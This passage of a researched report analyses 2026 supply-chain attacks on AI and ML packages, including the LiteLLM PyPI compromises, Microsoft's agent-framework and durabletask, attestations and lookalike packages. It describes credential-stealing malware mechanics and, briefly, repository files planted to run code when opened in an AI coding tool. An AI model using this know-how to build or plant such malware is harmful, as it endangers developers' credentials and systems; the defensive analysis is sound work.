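Large technology companies have similar problems. Fares, Gamage and Baudry (2026), in *Unpacking Security Scanners for GitHub Actions Workflows*, collected 2,722 workflows from popular repositories belonging to nine companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA. They checked 54 by hand and found weaknesses in 50. Most of the 448 weaknesses were minor by themselves, and 330 were dependencies without a fixed version. Only three workflows had an unsafe privileged trigger. The sample includes several companies that build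 machine learning software, but not PyTorch or TensorFlow, which have their own GitHub organisations.

Estimates of zizmor's reliability differ sharply between these studies. In the comparison by Fares and colleagues, only 23% of zizmor's findings on seven types of weakness were correct, and it detected 59% of the weaknesses that people had found. *Missing Security-Fix Backporting for GitHub Actions Workflows* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports 96.8% and 99.1% for the same two measures in a random sample of 200 files.

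Part of the gap may come from the zizmor versions, since Fares and colleagues used one from June 2025 and Ma and colleagues used a newer one. Their methods also differed. Fares and colleagues labelled each workflow themselves and compared their counts with the scanner's, while Ma and colleagues reviewed each of zizmor's findings and looked for anything it had missed. The higher figures probably mean that zizmor applies its own rules correctly, and the lower ones that experts often do not consider a match a real weakness. Nesbitt's counts are therefore a better measure of how common certain patterns are than of how many projects an attacker could break into.

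A project may also fix a flaw on one branch and leave it on another. Ma and colleagues checked whether flaws fixed in 69,865 changes to workflows on projects' main branches remained on their release branches. Of 474,490 release branches, 47.3% still had the flaw. Where developers had apparently carried the fix over deliberately, it took at least 243 days to reach half of the branches. Many of the branches were still in use, and flaws were about as common among those updated within the previous six months.

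### What has changed since 2023

GitHub's June 2026 restrictions on `pull_request_target` workflows and their caches do not affect the method used against PyTorch. That attack used the ordinary `pull_request` trigger and relied on files and programs left on the machine rather than on GitHub's cache.

A security plan that GitHub published in March 2026 would do more. According to Nesbitt, GitHub intends to separate write access to a repository from access to its secrets. At PyTorch, the researchers used a write token to obtain the bots' tokens, so this change could have stopped them at that point. GitHub also plans to let organisations ban `pull_request_target` and to let projects lock the exact version of every shared step. A planned firewall for outgoing traffic would cover only GitHub's hosted runners. None of the measures Nesbitt lists changes the contributor-approval rule, and in May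 2026 none had a firm release date.

Project owners can already block this attack route. Praetorian recommends requiring approval for all outside contributors, using ephemeral runners, and restricting self-hosted runners to specific workflows that maintainers have accepted into a protected branch. With the last restriction, an outsider could still edit a workflow in a pull request, but GitHub would not run the edited version on the project's machines.

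Scanners have become more dependable, but they cannot check everything. Trail of Bits' *We hardened zizmor's GitHub Actions static analyzer* (2026) describes a test on 41,253 workflows from 6,612 popular repositories. zizmor crashed on 45 of them, and the test led to 15 accepted improvements. The tool can also replace movable labels with exact versions automatically. However, zizmor reads only workflow files, so a repository with no warnings may still let any past contributor run code on its GPU servers.

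Maintainers seem to act on warnings mainly when an attack is in the news. Nesbitt repeatedly scanned the packages that PyPI classes as critical. Findings of steps without a fixed version fell from 7,446 to 6,320 between 6 and 28 April 2026, a period that included the `elementary-data` attack. They had risen slightly to 6,406 by 11 May, after two weeks without a comparable incident.

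## LiteLLM in March 2026 and Microsoft's agent-framework in November 2026

In March 2026 attackers obtained LiteLLM's PyPI publishing token and used it to upload two malicious versions from outside the project's pipeline. The researchers who broke into PyTorch's runners in 2023 never obtained a PyPI publishing token. In November 2026 someone published two malicious versions of `agent-framework`, Microsoft's package for building AI agents, apparently also by direct upload. In both 2026 attacks, the files on PyPI contained code that was not in the project's repository.

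### From a security scanner to a publishing token

The attack on LiteLLM began with the Trivy security scanner, which LiteLLM's pipeline ran. According to Akamai (2026), the group TeamPCP used an access token stolen from Trivy three weeks earlier through a misconfigured `pull_request_target` workflow. This is consistent with the AI-run bot's break-in at Trivy, after which someone used a stolen token to push commits.

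Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces what followed. On 19 March the attackers released a malicious version of Trivy. They also moved 76 of the 77 version labels on Trivy's ready-made GitHub step to malicious code, so projects that used those labels ran it at their next scan without changing anything. The code searched the runner for credentials, and the attackers used them to break into more projects. They spread a worm through 47 npm packages, then altered scanning tools from the security company Checkmarx. They reached LiteLLM on 24 March.

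Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run the company behind LiteLLM, explain in *Security Townhall Updates* how a malicious version of the vulnerability scanner Trivy gained access to LiteLLM's secrets. Their pipeline did not pin Trivy to a specific version, so it installed the compromised one. Every step ran in a shared environment on CircleCI, a commercial build service, and that environment held the permanent credentials for publishing to PyPI and to container registries. Trivy could therefore read all of these credentials, although a vulnerability scan needs none of them.

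Accounts differ on what the attackers stole. LiteLLM's first notice, *Security Update* (2026), suggested that they had taken over a maintainer's PyPI account. That would have been worse than a stolen token, because a project's owner can also change who may publish it. But PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) and OSV's advisory, *Two litellm versions published containing credential harvesting malware* (2026), both attribute the compromise to an exposed token, which fits the later explanation by Dholakia and Jaff.

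The theft must have happened between 19 March, when the malicious Trivy appeared, and the morning of 24 March. The attackers could therefore have kept the token for days before using it. An upload token from trusted publishing would have expired after 15 minutes.

### Two versions with different triggers

The attackers uploaded version 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC and version 1.82.8 at 10:52. Neither had a matching tag or release on GitHub. Both contained the same program for stealing credentials, but each version started it differently.

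In version 1.82.7, the attackers hid the program in `proxy_server.py`, part of the LiteLLM server that passes requests to model providers. The program ran only when something loaded that module, so developers who used LiteLLM purely as a library would not have started it. The OSV advisory states that importing any module from the package was enough to run the program, but its evidence for 1.82.7 is a line in `proxy_server.py`, which supports the narrower description.

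Version 1.82.8 kept that code and added a `.pth` startup file, so the program also ran whenever Python started. The attackers presumably added the file to reach the many users who never run the server.

PyPI says that the malware ran on installation, and FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* makes the same claim about version 1.82.8. Strictly speaking, a startup file runs only when the next Python process starts.

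The program collected SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords, environment variables, shell history and cryptocurrency wallets. It encrypted them and sent them to a domain whose name resembled LiteLLM's. The malware contained only a public key, so someone who recorded the traffic could not read it without the attackers' private key, whereas the earlier `torchtriton` program had contained the key needed to decrypt its stolen data.

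It then tried to install a background service, disguised as system telemetry, that would fetch and run more programs. On a cluster managed with Kubernetes, a system for running containers on many machines, it tried to read all the cluster's secrets and install the same service on every machine. Uninstalling LiteLLM would not have removed this service.

PyPI and LiteLLM both say the attackers got in through Trivy. FutureSearch instead attributes the attack on LiteLLM to a malicious Checkmarx scanner, possibly because the service took its instructions from a domain that imitated Checkmarx's name. The attackers had compromised Checkmarx's tools the day before the LiteLLM attack.

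### The bug that exposed the malware

Callum McMahon, an engineer at FutureSearch, an AI company that uses LiteLLM, was the first person to report the attack to PyPI. His account, FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026), includes a transcript of the investigation. At 10:58, six minutes after the upload of 1.82.8, his code editor started a plugin that depended on LiteLLM, and uv automatically downloaded the newest version. His own project restricted LiteLLM to older versions, but that limit did not apply to the plugin.

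The startup file launched a second Python process to steal data. Because that process also read the startup file, it launched a third, which launched a fourth, and so on. McMahon's laptop slowed severely as it ran about 11,000 processes, and he forced it to shut down at 11:09. The malware had begun to install its background service two minutes earlier, but the file it had created for this was still empty.

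He asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, to find out what had happened. Its first answer was that the strange commands were not malware and probably came from a coding session stuck in a loop. It found the startup file only at 11:40, after he asked it to keep looking. At 11:58 he had it download a fresh copy of the package into an isolated container, which confirmed that PyPI was still distributing the malware. He emailed PyPI's security team immediately, and FutureSearch published a warning four minutes later.

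McMahon concludes that AI tools let developers with no security training raise the alarm much faster. The transcript supports his claim about speed, since he had an answer 27 minutes after he began investigating. But he might have stopped at the first diagnosis, which was wrong, and he says it took some scepticism to get the assistant to look for malice.

The attackers could easily have avoided the bug. Eight months later, the malware in `agent-framework` set a marker that stopped its child processes from running it again. If the LiteLLM malware had done the same, McMahon's laptop would have kept working and he would have had no reason to investigate.

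According to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), the project owner's GitHub account closed the public report of the attack as "not planned", and hundreds of bots filled it with spam. A later analysis found that 76% of the bot accounts had also helped suppress reports about Trivy. The closure suggests that the attackers controlled a maintainer's GitHub account as well as the publishing token, although LiteLLM found no malicious code on its main branch.

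### How long the files were available

Published figures for the exposure range from 40 minutes to three hours. The three-hour figure is from an alert by NHS Digital (2026), which serves England's health service. All times are in UTC and start with the upload of 1.82.7.

| Source | Upload | Quarantine | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | 10:39 | No time given | About 40 minutes |
| FutureSearch | 10:39 | 11:25 | 46 minutes |
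| PyPI | 10:39 | About 13:11 | 2 hours 32 minutes |
| NHS Digital | 10:39 | 13:38 | 2 hours 59 minutes |

PyPI's figure is the most reliable because PyPI imposed the quarantine and has the records. PyPI reports intervals rather than clock times, but they can be checked. It received the first report 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, at 11:58, the same minute McMahon sent his email.

The two shorter figures cannot be right. McMahon downloaded the malicious file from PyPI 33 minutes after the quarantine time his own company later published. In its notice, LiteLLM also contradicts its figure of 40 minutes by warning everyone who installed the package before 16:00, when LiteLLM and PyPI had finished deleting the files.

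### How many people installed them

PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the two versions before the quarantine. FutureSearch counted 46,996, but only for the first 46 minutes. In that time, people downloaded 1.82.8 more than twice as often as 1.82.7.

LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installations a minute. PyPI compared this rate with the malicious downloads and estimated that 40 to 50% of all installations had no fixed version and took the newest release.

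Many of these users had probably installed LiteLLM only as a dependency of another package. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages on PyPI that depended on it directly, and 2,054 of them (88%) allowed the malicious versions. Most set only a minimum version, and another 383 set an upper limit too high to exclude 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. Anyone who installed one of these packages that morning could have received the malware, unless a lock file (a record of exact versions) held LiteLLM at an older release. LiteLLM's official container image was safe for this reason.

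As with `torchtriton`, none of these numbers is a count of infected machines, although FutureSearch treats each of the 23,142 pip downloads of 1.82.8 as an infected environment.

In August, OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, put the impact much higher, at more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 pipelines. This AI-generated summary does not explain whether the figures are a count of victims identified from stolen data or an estimate of who might have been exposed.

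The figure of 434,000 pipelines is more than three times the number of malicious downloads that PyPI recorded. Company mirrors and container images could explain some of the difference, because they let many pipelines share one download. But the figure may also include pipelines that used LiteLLM without running the malware, or victims of the wider Trivy campaign. Until someone publishes the method, the figure is not good evidence that so many pipelines ran the malware, and the figure of 2,500 organisations is equally uncertain.

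### LiteLLM's new pipeline

LiteLLM stopped all releases, replaced its credentials and hired Mandiant, Google's incident response company. It also compared the 20 PyPI releases before the attack with the source code on GitHub and found that they matched. On 30 March it published version 1.83.0 from a new pipeline that ran tests, security scans and publishing in separate environments.

FutureSearch argues that trusted publishing would have prevented the attack. LiteLLM published from CircleCI, which PyPI does not accept as a trusted publisher, so the company had to move its publishing to GitHub to use it. Keeping the Trivy scan separate from publishing matters just as much, because a malicious Trivy inside the publishing job could have requested an upload token.

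These changes closed the route the attackers had used in March, but in October different attackers compromised the release pipeline itself, as Dholakia, Jaffer and colleagues announced in *Contained* (2026).

### Two unexpected releases from Microsoft

Microsoft Agent Framework is an open-source toolkit for building AI agents and coordinating their work. Attackers hijacked its `agent-framework` package, a meta-package that exists mainly to install the toolkit's other packages. The package has about 41,000 weekly downloads, according to *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026), an analysis for the security company Wiz.

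On 17 November 2026 someone uploaded version 1.26.1 at 20:35 UTC and version 1.26.2 at about 21:08. Both disappeared from PyPI at roughly 21:20 according to Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes*, or about 21:30 according to Read, so the first version was available for 45 to 55 minutes.

Read found several signs that nobody had made 1.26.1 through the project's normal release process:

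- Microsoft's genuine releases consist of a wheel and a source distribution, but 1.26.1 was only a wheel.
- The GitHub repository had no tag or release for 1.26.1, and its main branch did not contain the malicious code.
- Microsoft normally releases `agent-framework-core`, the package with the main functions, at the same time and under the same version number. There was no core version 1.26.1, and the malicious package still required 1.26.0.

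The simplest explanation is that the attacker took the genuine 1.26.0 wheel, added the malware, changed the version number and uploaded the result. Read describes 1.26.2 as a repacked copy of 1.26.1.

Missing source code does not rule out a hijacked pipeline, as the first two malicious Ultralytics releases showed. The missing source distribution and the unchanged core dependency are better evidence of a direct upload, since a normal run of Microsoft's release process would have produced both packages in full. But an attacker who had rewritten the workflow could have left the same traces, so Read concludes only that a direct upload may have happened.

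### What the attackers could have received

Like LiteLLM 1.82.8, both versions used a startup file to launch the malware, which mainly targeted Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The malware searched for passwords, Hugging Face tokens and variables with names such as OPENAI. It also requested temporary credentials for 12 Azure services from any machine with permission to use them.

The malware in version 1.26.2 also targeted GitHub's identity tokens. A company can configure Azure to accept such a token from a particular workflow instead of a stored password, on the same principle as trusted publishing. If one of these workflows installed 1.26.2, the malware could request a token and the attacker could exchange it for access to the company's Azure account. Companies that had removed all stored secrets were therefore still at risk while the job was running.

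Like the malware in Ultralytics 8.3.45, this malware sent everything to a free web service that keeps at most 100 requests. According to Read, the service captured no more than 50 requests. A number this low is plausible because, at the package's usual download rate, people would have downloaded all its versions together about 220 times in 55 minutes.

The attacker may have reached fewer than 50 machines, because one machine could send a new request each time Python started. But a single request could contain every credential the malware found on a build server, including tokens for publishing other packages.

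### Microsoft's explanation

Taylor (2026) gave Microsoft's account on 25 November in *Microsoft Agent Framework repository update*. He confirmed that someone had uploaded both versions without authorisation and that the malicious code was in the published packages, not in the repository. He did not say how the attacker had gained permission to publish.

Microsoft had made the repository private on 18 November, according to *Microsoft Agent Framework Was Taken Offline* (Tadros, 2026). Taylor called this a precaution and said the repository would stay closed until Microsoft was confident that reopening it was safe. It was still closed on 1 December, with no date for its return, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft Agent Framework* (2026).

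The closure suggests that Microsoft had not ruled out a wider break-in. If the company had been sure that the attacker held only a PyPI token, it could have revoked the token and left the source code online. The closure also prevents outsiders from examining the project's workflows and run logs, the kinds of records they used to reconstruct the Ultralytics attack within days.

Taylor advised anyone who had installed either version to replace every credential it could access and rebuild the machine from a clean image, rather than just going back to 1.26.0. He also warned that copies might remain in pip caches, container images and company mirrors after PyPI removed the files.

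### The earlier durabletask case

Attackers had already hijacked another Microsoft package, `durabletask`, in 2026. It belongs to an Azure service for coordinating long-running tasks and had more than 400,000 downloads a month. StepSecurity reports that the attackers uploaded three malicious versions directly to PyPI within 35 minutes. None of them had a matching tag, release or pipeline run on GitHub. Microsoft confirmed the compromise.

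The cause is clearer than for `agent-framework`. StepSecurity traces the uploads to a stolen publishing token and links them to a contributor's account. The attackers used that account again on 5 June to push files to the package's GitHub repository. The files would run code when a developer opened the project in an AI coding tool. GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories within hours. As with Ultralytics, the attackers still had access after the malicious releases were gone.

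Read had found no link between the March and November incidents. They clearly resemble each other, but anyone with a stolen token can skip the pipeline and upload several versions in quick succession, so the resemblance does not show that the same people were responsible.

### Other hijacked packages

Three days after the LiteLLM attack, the same campaign reached `telnyx`, a library for telephone services. It is not machine learning software, but its compromise shows that stolen credentials let the attackers reach beyond machine learning packages. The malware started when a program imported the library, and it encrypted its data with the same public key as the LiteLLM malware, according to Datadog Security Labs. PyPI's automatic quarantine, which gives extra weight to reports from trusted researchers, stopped the malicious versions after 3 hours 42 minutes. They were available for over an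 hour longer than LiteLLM's, even though the quarantine required no manual action from PyPI staff.

The worm that spread from TanStack on 11 May also reached PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) on that attack lists version 2.4.6 of `mistralai`, the library for calling Mistral's models, among the malicious releases. This information comes from the security company Aikido, not from Mistral. LiteLLM's users were safe this time because LiteLLM contacts Mistral's service directly instead of installing the library.

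PyPI also quarantined version 0.10.1 of `guardrails-ai`, a framework for checking language model output, within about two hours of its publication, according to Vulners' *PT-2026-41973*. A stolen token or a hijacked workflow like TanStack's could explain both this release and Mistral's.

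## The LiteLLM release of October 2026 that the official pipeline signed

On 21 October 2026 LiteLLM published version 1.107.0, which contained a program for stealing credentials. In March, attackers had uploaded malicious versions with a stolen publishing token. This time, LiteLLM said, "our own release pipeline built, signed and published" the malicious version. The signatures were genuine because the attacker had taken over the GitHub accounts that controlled the pipeline.

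### What LiteLLM had changed since March

The pipeline that LiteLLM announced on 30 March used trusted publishing and separated tests and scans from releases. Dholakia adds in *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* that releases now came from a separate repository and that LiteLLM signed its container images with Cosign, Sigstore's signing tool. The company also locked its version labels on Docker Hub, the largest public registry for container images, so that nobody could later move a label to a different image. LiteLLM planned to add SLSA build provenance but had not yet done so.

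According to Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, an authorised engineer had to start each release, which then had to be approved from a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. Only a few people could approve changes to the release repository.

However, the repository rules and the release approval were settings in LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, and anyone with an owner's access could change them.

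### From an old key to an owner's account

On 27 May someone at LiteLLM committed a configuration file to a public repository. The file contained the master key to the company's installation of LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental system in which AI agents write code and open pull requests. Staff soon noticed the mistake, removed the file from the branch's history by overwriting the commit, and listed the exposed keys for revocation. But they never revoked the master key, so anyone who had already copied it could still use it.

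The agents needed a GitHub token to open pull requests. LiteLLM had given them an unrestricted token belonging to the owner of its GitHub organisation, though it could have created a separate account for them with access to only a few repositories. On 10 October the attacker used the master key to enter the platform and took this token, which gave them control of every LiteLLM repository. Wang adds that GitHub does not require a second login step when someone uses such a token, even for sensitive changes to an organisation.

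The attacker then pushed branches containing workflows that sent out any secrets the pipeline could read. The secrets included the GitHub tokens of two engineers with maintainer rights and credentials for several other internal systems. The attacker mainly searched those systems for keys to commercial model providers.

*New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain* (Zanki, 2026) supports this part of the account. Zanki, of the security company Socket, found that workflows for stealing secrets had run in LiteLLM's GitHub repository 11 days before the malicious release, which also puts them on 10 October. The break-in had therefore left traces on GitHub before it harmed any users.

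LiteLLM's first theory was that the tokens had leaked through the logs of an internal server exposed to the internet. Two early reports repeat it: *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (Park, 2026), a summary for Korean PyTorch users, and *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026). Wang's later post replaces that theory. LiteLLM is the only source for most of the attack chain, but its final account is more believable because it embarrasses the company.

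### How one attacker satisfied a rule for two people

LiteLLM's release workflow fetched the source code from the repository `BerriAI/litellm`. The attacker put a modified copy in a repository with almost the same name, `Berri-AI/litellm`, and tried to make the workflow fetch that copy instead. They first proposed the change in the normal way but could not get the approval to merge it. They then used the owner's token to switch off the repository's restrictions and pushed the change directly.

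The release still needed approval. Earlier that week LiteLLM had temporarily relaxed the rule about the office device to publish more often and add bug fixes to older versions. This meant any engineer could start a release and any other could approve it. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

Requiring two people is meant to keep one compromised account from being enough. GitHub can only check for two accounts, though, and one person held the tokens for both. Stealing a second engineer's token would not have satisfied the original rule, because the approving account was tied to a device in the office.

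Even so, relaxing the rule probably did not decide the outcome. Wang points out that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the device requirement, just as they had removed the restrictions on the release repository. LiteLLM believes the attacker used separate engineers' tokens to leave fewer suspicious entries in the audit log. The original rule would have forced another conspicuous change, but someone would have had to notice it before the release went out at 4:40 a.m. California time.

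With trusted publishing, PyPI can check that a job ran in a GitHub environment with the right name, but it does not check who approved the job or whether the environment still required approval. An approval step outside GitHub would have been harder to remove with a stolen GitHub token.

### Publication and removal

Park gives the times for each registry, all in UTC on 21 October. GHCR is GitHub's own registry for container images.

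| Registry | Published | Removed | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyPI | 11:39 | 13:23 | 1 hour 43 minutes |
| GHCR | 11:46 | 13:51 | 2 hours 4 minutes |
| Docker Hub | 11:46 | 14:20 | 2 hours 33 minutes |

LiteLLM learned of the release shortly before 13:00, about 80 minutes after it appeared. Park credits researchers at the security company Upwind with the first report. Docker Hub took longest because LiteLLM had to wake the people who had access to it.

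Locking the version labels on Docker Hub made no difference, because `v1.107.0` was a new label. Three other labels, including `latest`, are supposed to move to the newest image, so they moved to the malicious one. LiteLLM's private registry for business customers was not affected.

Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, less than half of PyPI's figure for the two malicious versions in March. The article refers to tens of thousands of affected users, but, as in March, the download count doesn't show how many machines were infected.

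Those who did run the release had little time to react. About four and a half hours after the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon Web Services credentials to see which AI models the accounts could use. Every public registry had removed the release by then, but that did not revoke the stolen credentials.

The malware used Python's startup files, so it ran even if no program imported LiteLLM. *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026) reports that it collected SSH keys, cloud credentials and browser passwords, along with the model providers' keys that a LiteLLM server keeps in its database. A second program contacted the attacker every hour for more code to run. The stolen data went to a domain that resembled LiteLLM's. The attacker had registered the domain on 13 October, three days after taking the owner's token, so they were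 probably already planning a malicious release.

### What the published source revealed

Singh, of the security company SafeDep, compared the files in the release's source distribution with those in LiteLLM's public repository. The repository's `v1.107.0` tag was clean but did not match the release. It pointed to a commit made at 06:59 UTC, whose settings gave the version number as 1.108.0.

The published source instead matched a commit made at 08:50, apart from five edited files. The attacker had therefore copied LiteLLM's code less than three hours before publishing it. Four of the edits only added a reference to a README file, and LiteLLM's genuine version 1.106.2 had the same edits. The fifth added a line to the build settings that made the build tool copy a folder named `cook`, which contained the malware, into the wheels.

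The source distribution did not include the folder, so someone who reviewed only that distribution would have seen one new line referring to a missing folder. All seven wheels contained three extra files.

Singh's comparison did not depend on a signature, and others could have made it as soon as the release appeared. But it would be hard to turn into an automatic rule. A rule that every release must exactly match its tag would also have blocked version 1.106.2, because of the README edits. A looser rule would have to allow those four edits and still flag the fifth as suspicious.

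### Whether a strict verifier would have rejected it

LiteLLM signed its container images with a stored key until November. Its recommended check verified an image's signature against a specific copy of the public key, which nobody could replace unnoticed. The malicious image would have passed this check because the official pipeline had signed it with LiteLLM's key. LiteLLM replaced the key on 23 October, and its *Docker Image Security Guide* now advises users to trust the old key only on images published before version 1.107.0.

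The result of verifying the PyPI release depends on whether the attestation covers only the upload or also the source. A publish attestation for 1.107.0 would have named LiteLLM's correct release repository and workflow, so even a verifier that required that exact workflow and branch would have accepted the file. Cornelißen reports that the signature and origin looked correct. The certificate would settle the matter, and if the publishing job obtained one, Sigstore's log should still contain it even though PyPI has removed the release.

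LiteLLM used a separate release repository, which kept publishing credentials away from the tests but unintentionally weakened the link between the signature and the source. At Ultralytics, the workflow and the source code were in the same repository, so the commit recorded in the attestation led investigators straight to the code. At LiteLLM, the certificate would have pointed to a commit in the release repository, while the code came from somewhere else. The attestation need not have included the name `Berri-AI/litellm` at all.

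SLSA build provenance could restore that link if it listed every repository the build used. SLSA's format can record them, but the specification does not require the list to be complete, even at L3.

The following table shows how 1.107.0 would probably have fared under several possible rules.

| Rule | Likely result | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The signature is valid and the file is unchanged | Accept | The attacker's files had real signatures |
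| The exact release workflow and branch signed the file | Accept | The attacker used that workflow |
| The release workflow has not changed since the last release | Reject | Legitimate changes also cause a rejection |
| Someone reviewed the last change to the release workflow | Reject | The project must publish reliable records of its reviews |
| The build used only the official source repository | Reject | The provenance must list every source |
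| The published source matches the tag | Reject | Genuine LiteLLM releases also fail |

A strict policy could therefore have rejected the release, but only by checking more than the publisher's identity. Few users could have applied the last four rules without help from LiteLLM.

in-toto, a framework for recording the steps of a build, offers one way to combine such checks. A project signs a plan that states who should carry out each step and which files should pass from one step to the next. If the plan had required source from the official repository, a verifier could have rejected a build that started from the copy. LiteLLM would have had to keep the key for signing the plan where the owner's GitHub token could not reach it, or the attacker could simply have approved a new plan.

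Since 15 November LiteLLM has signed its images without a stored key, using short-lived Sigstore certificates that name the release workflow. Its guide tells users to require that exact identity instead of a looser pattern. These changes make it harder to sign an image outside the pipeline, but they would not have stopped the October attack, because the attacker ran the workflow that LiteLLM now tells users to trust.

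### Other malicious releases with valid attestations

Other projects had this problem earlier in 2026. The TanStack releases in May had valid attestations because the attackers' code had reached the project's publishing job. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in September the security company CloudSEK linked a campaign called GHAPPIER to a hijacked npm package with valid provenance from trusted publishing.

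A less certain example is `tensorlake`, an npm package for developers of AI applications. Socket's *TensorLake npm SDK Compromised in ChainDrop Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Attack* (2026) reported on 8 October that version 0.5.144 contained credential-stealing malware. Daws (2026), in *ChainDrop supply chain attack injects credential-stealing worm into Tensorlake SDK*, says the malware started from a preinstall script, which npm runs before it installs the package. Unlike the malware in LiteLLM's wheels, it did not have to wait for another program to start. The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026) describes the malware as a worm that can publish infected versions of other packages.

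*Shai-Hulud Worm Steals AI Credentials via Tensorlake npm* (Cross, 2026) reports that the worm generates valid Sigstore attestations as it spreads. This is a news article, so it is weaker evidence than the technical account of the TanStack attack. The claim also concerns the packages the worm infects next, so it does not establish that `tensorlake` 0.5.144 itself had a valid attestation.

The claim is technically plausible if the worm runs inside a publishing job, as the TanStack attackers' code did. The worm could not sign as the project's workflow from a developer's laptop, because GitHub issues identity tokens only to running workflows. A valid attestation from an infected project would therefore be evidence that the worm had reached the project's pipeline.

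Cross also reports that the worm installs a program that monitors the stolen GitHub token and deletes the user's home directory if the token stops working. Victims therefore need to remove that program before they revoke the token, although the usual advice is to revoke stolen credentials first.

### Whether these cases discredit attestations

These attacks make it easy to argue against attestations. Users check signatures to avoid malicious software, but LiteLLM 1.107.0 would have passed the check, which might even have made them less careful. A user with a lock file from the previous day would have stayed on a safe version without checking any signatures.

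In *Signing is for the bad days*, Nesbitt (2026) writes that he has repeatedly talked with people who doubt that signatures add anything to encrypted downloads and recorded hashes. He replies that a hash in a lock file shows only that the file has not changed since the user recorded the hash, not that it was the right file in the first place. He argues that signing is useful when someone compromises a build server or replaces a file on a mirror.

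That argument works well for the mirror, because whoever replaces the file cannot produce the project's signature, but it is less convincing for a compromised build. The attacker made LiteLLM's pipeline build the wrong files, and the pipeline then signed them, so the signature could not show that the files were the right ones.

Attestations can also help investigators after an attack. A valid attestation from the release workflow largely rules out a stolen PyPI token used outside that workflow, so investigators can concentrate on the source, the workflow, the runner and the accounts that control them. Outsiders had no such evidence for Microsoft's `agent-framework`, so they could not rule out either a direct upload or a hijacked pipeline.

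In LiteLLM's case, however, investigators learned most of what had happened from evidence other than attestations. Singh worked from the published files, Zanki found the earlier workflow runs, and LiteLLM traced the stolen tokens through its own systems. Attestations had contributed more to the Ultralytics investigation.

An attacker who controls a whole GitHub organisation can use an owner's token to delete repositories, releases and workflow logs, as the attacker who deleted 178 Trivy releases did. The token cannot delete entries from Sigstore's public log, because someone else runs it. The log therefore still shows when a signature was made and which workflow made it.

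Trusted publishing also made the second attack on LiteLLM harder. In March a single leaked token was enough to upload a malicious release from anywhere. In October the attacker used three GitHub tokens and a copy of the repository, and had to change a protected workflow. But *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) notes that trusted publishing makes the workflow's identity the publishing credential. LiteLLM no longer had a permanent PyPI token to protect, but an owner's GitHub token could change the workflow, and LiteLLM had given that token to an experimental system for AI agents.

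## Lookalike packages aimed at AI developers

To publish a lookalike package, an attacker needs only a PyPI account and a name that developers might mistake for something they want. The attacker then waits for people to mistype the real name, guess at one, or find the package in a search. By contrast, the attacker in the second LiteLLM attack, in October 2026, used three stolen GitHub tokens to publish malware through the project's own release pipeline. Most of the evidence about lookalike packages comes from security companies that scan new uploads to the package indexes and publish their findings.

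### Kinds of deception

The simplest way to deceive developers is to misspell a popular package's name. Mend.io's *Over 100 Malicious Packages Target Popular ML PyPi Libraries* describes `PyToich` and `Matplotltib`, published in March 2024 to catch people who mistyped PyTorch or Matplotlib, a plotting library.

Other attackers add a plausible suffix to a real package's name. In June 2026, the people behind the Mini Shai-Hulud worm published `langchain-core-mcp`, according to SC Media. LangChain is a framework for building applications on language models, `langchain-core` is its central package, and MCP is a standard for connecting models to outside tools. A developer who uses LangChain and MCP could reasonably expect this package to exist, so the attack doesn't depend on a typing mistake.

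Some malicious packages pose as clients for popular AI models. VPN Central's *Trojanized PyPI package hermes-px steals AI prompts* reports that the security company JFrog found all four versions of hermes-px, a package from April 2026, to be malicious. Its author advertised privacy through Tor, a network that hides users' addresses, and included an altered copy of a leaked Claude Code prompt, probably to make the product look more capable. The package sent users' prompts and the model's answers to an outside database. A fake client collects this text through normal use, so it doesn't have to search the machine for secrets as most malware does.

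npm has fake clients too. OSV (2026) lists `free-anthropic-claude`, whose name would appeal to people hoping to avoid Anthropic's charges, and another of OSV's entries describes a package of June 2026 aimed at developers searching for Claude's programming tools.

Some malicious packages have names that only sound like AI software. OffSeq's *nebulallm (PyPI) · Malicious Code* (2026) classifies `nebulallm` as typosquatting, although the name is not an obvious misspelling of any well-known package. Version 1.4.3 replaced the normal install command with one that ran harmful code. This works only with a source distribution, so users who accept only wheels would have avoided it.

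An attacker can also hide the code in a data file, such as a saved model. Many models are stored in pickle, Python's format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and these can call almost any function, so opening a malicious file can run the attacker's code. A reviewer who reads only a package's Python files will not find the code. Since version 2.6, PyTorch has by default blocked arbitrary instructions when it loads a model, but this does not protect a program that opens the file with Python's own pickle module.

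The Hacker News' *8 Malicious PyPI Packages Use Python Dependencies as Keys* (2026) describes an attacker who used a pickle file in this way, though not one posing as a model. The package `mailreader` was a working mail parser with its malicious code in a pickle file named `default.config`. The campaign's eight packages were small general utilities and did not target AI developers. But the method would suit machine learning packages well, because developers expect them to include large data files that nobody can read.

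### The wave of March 2024

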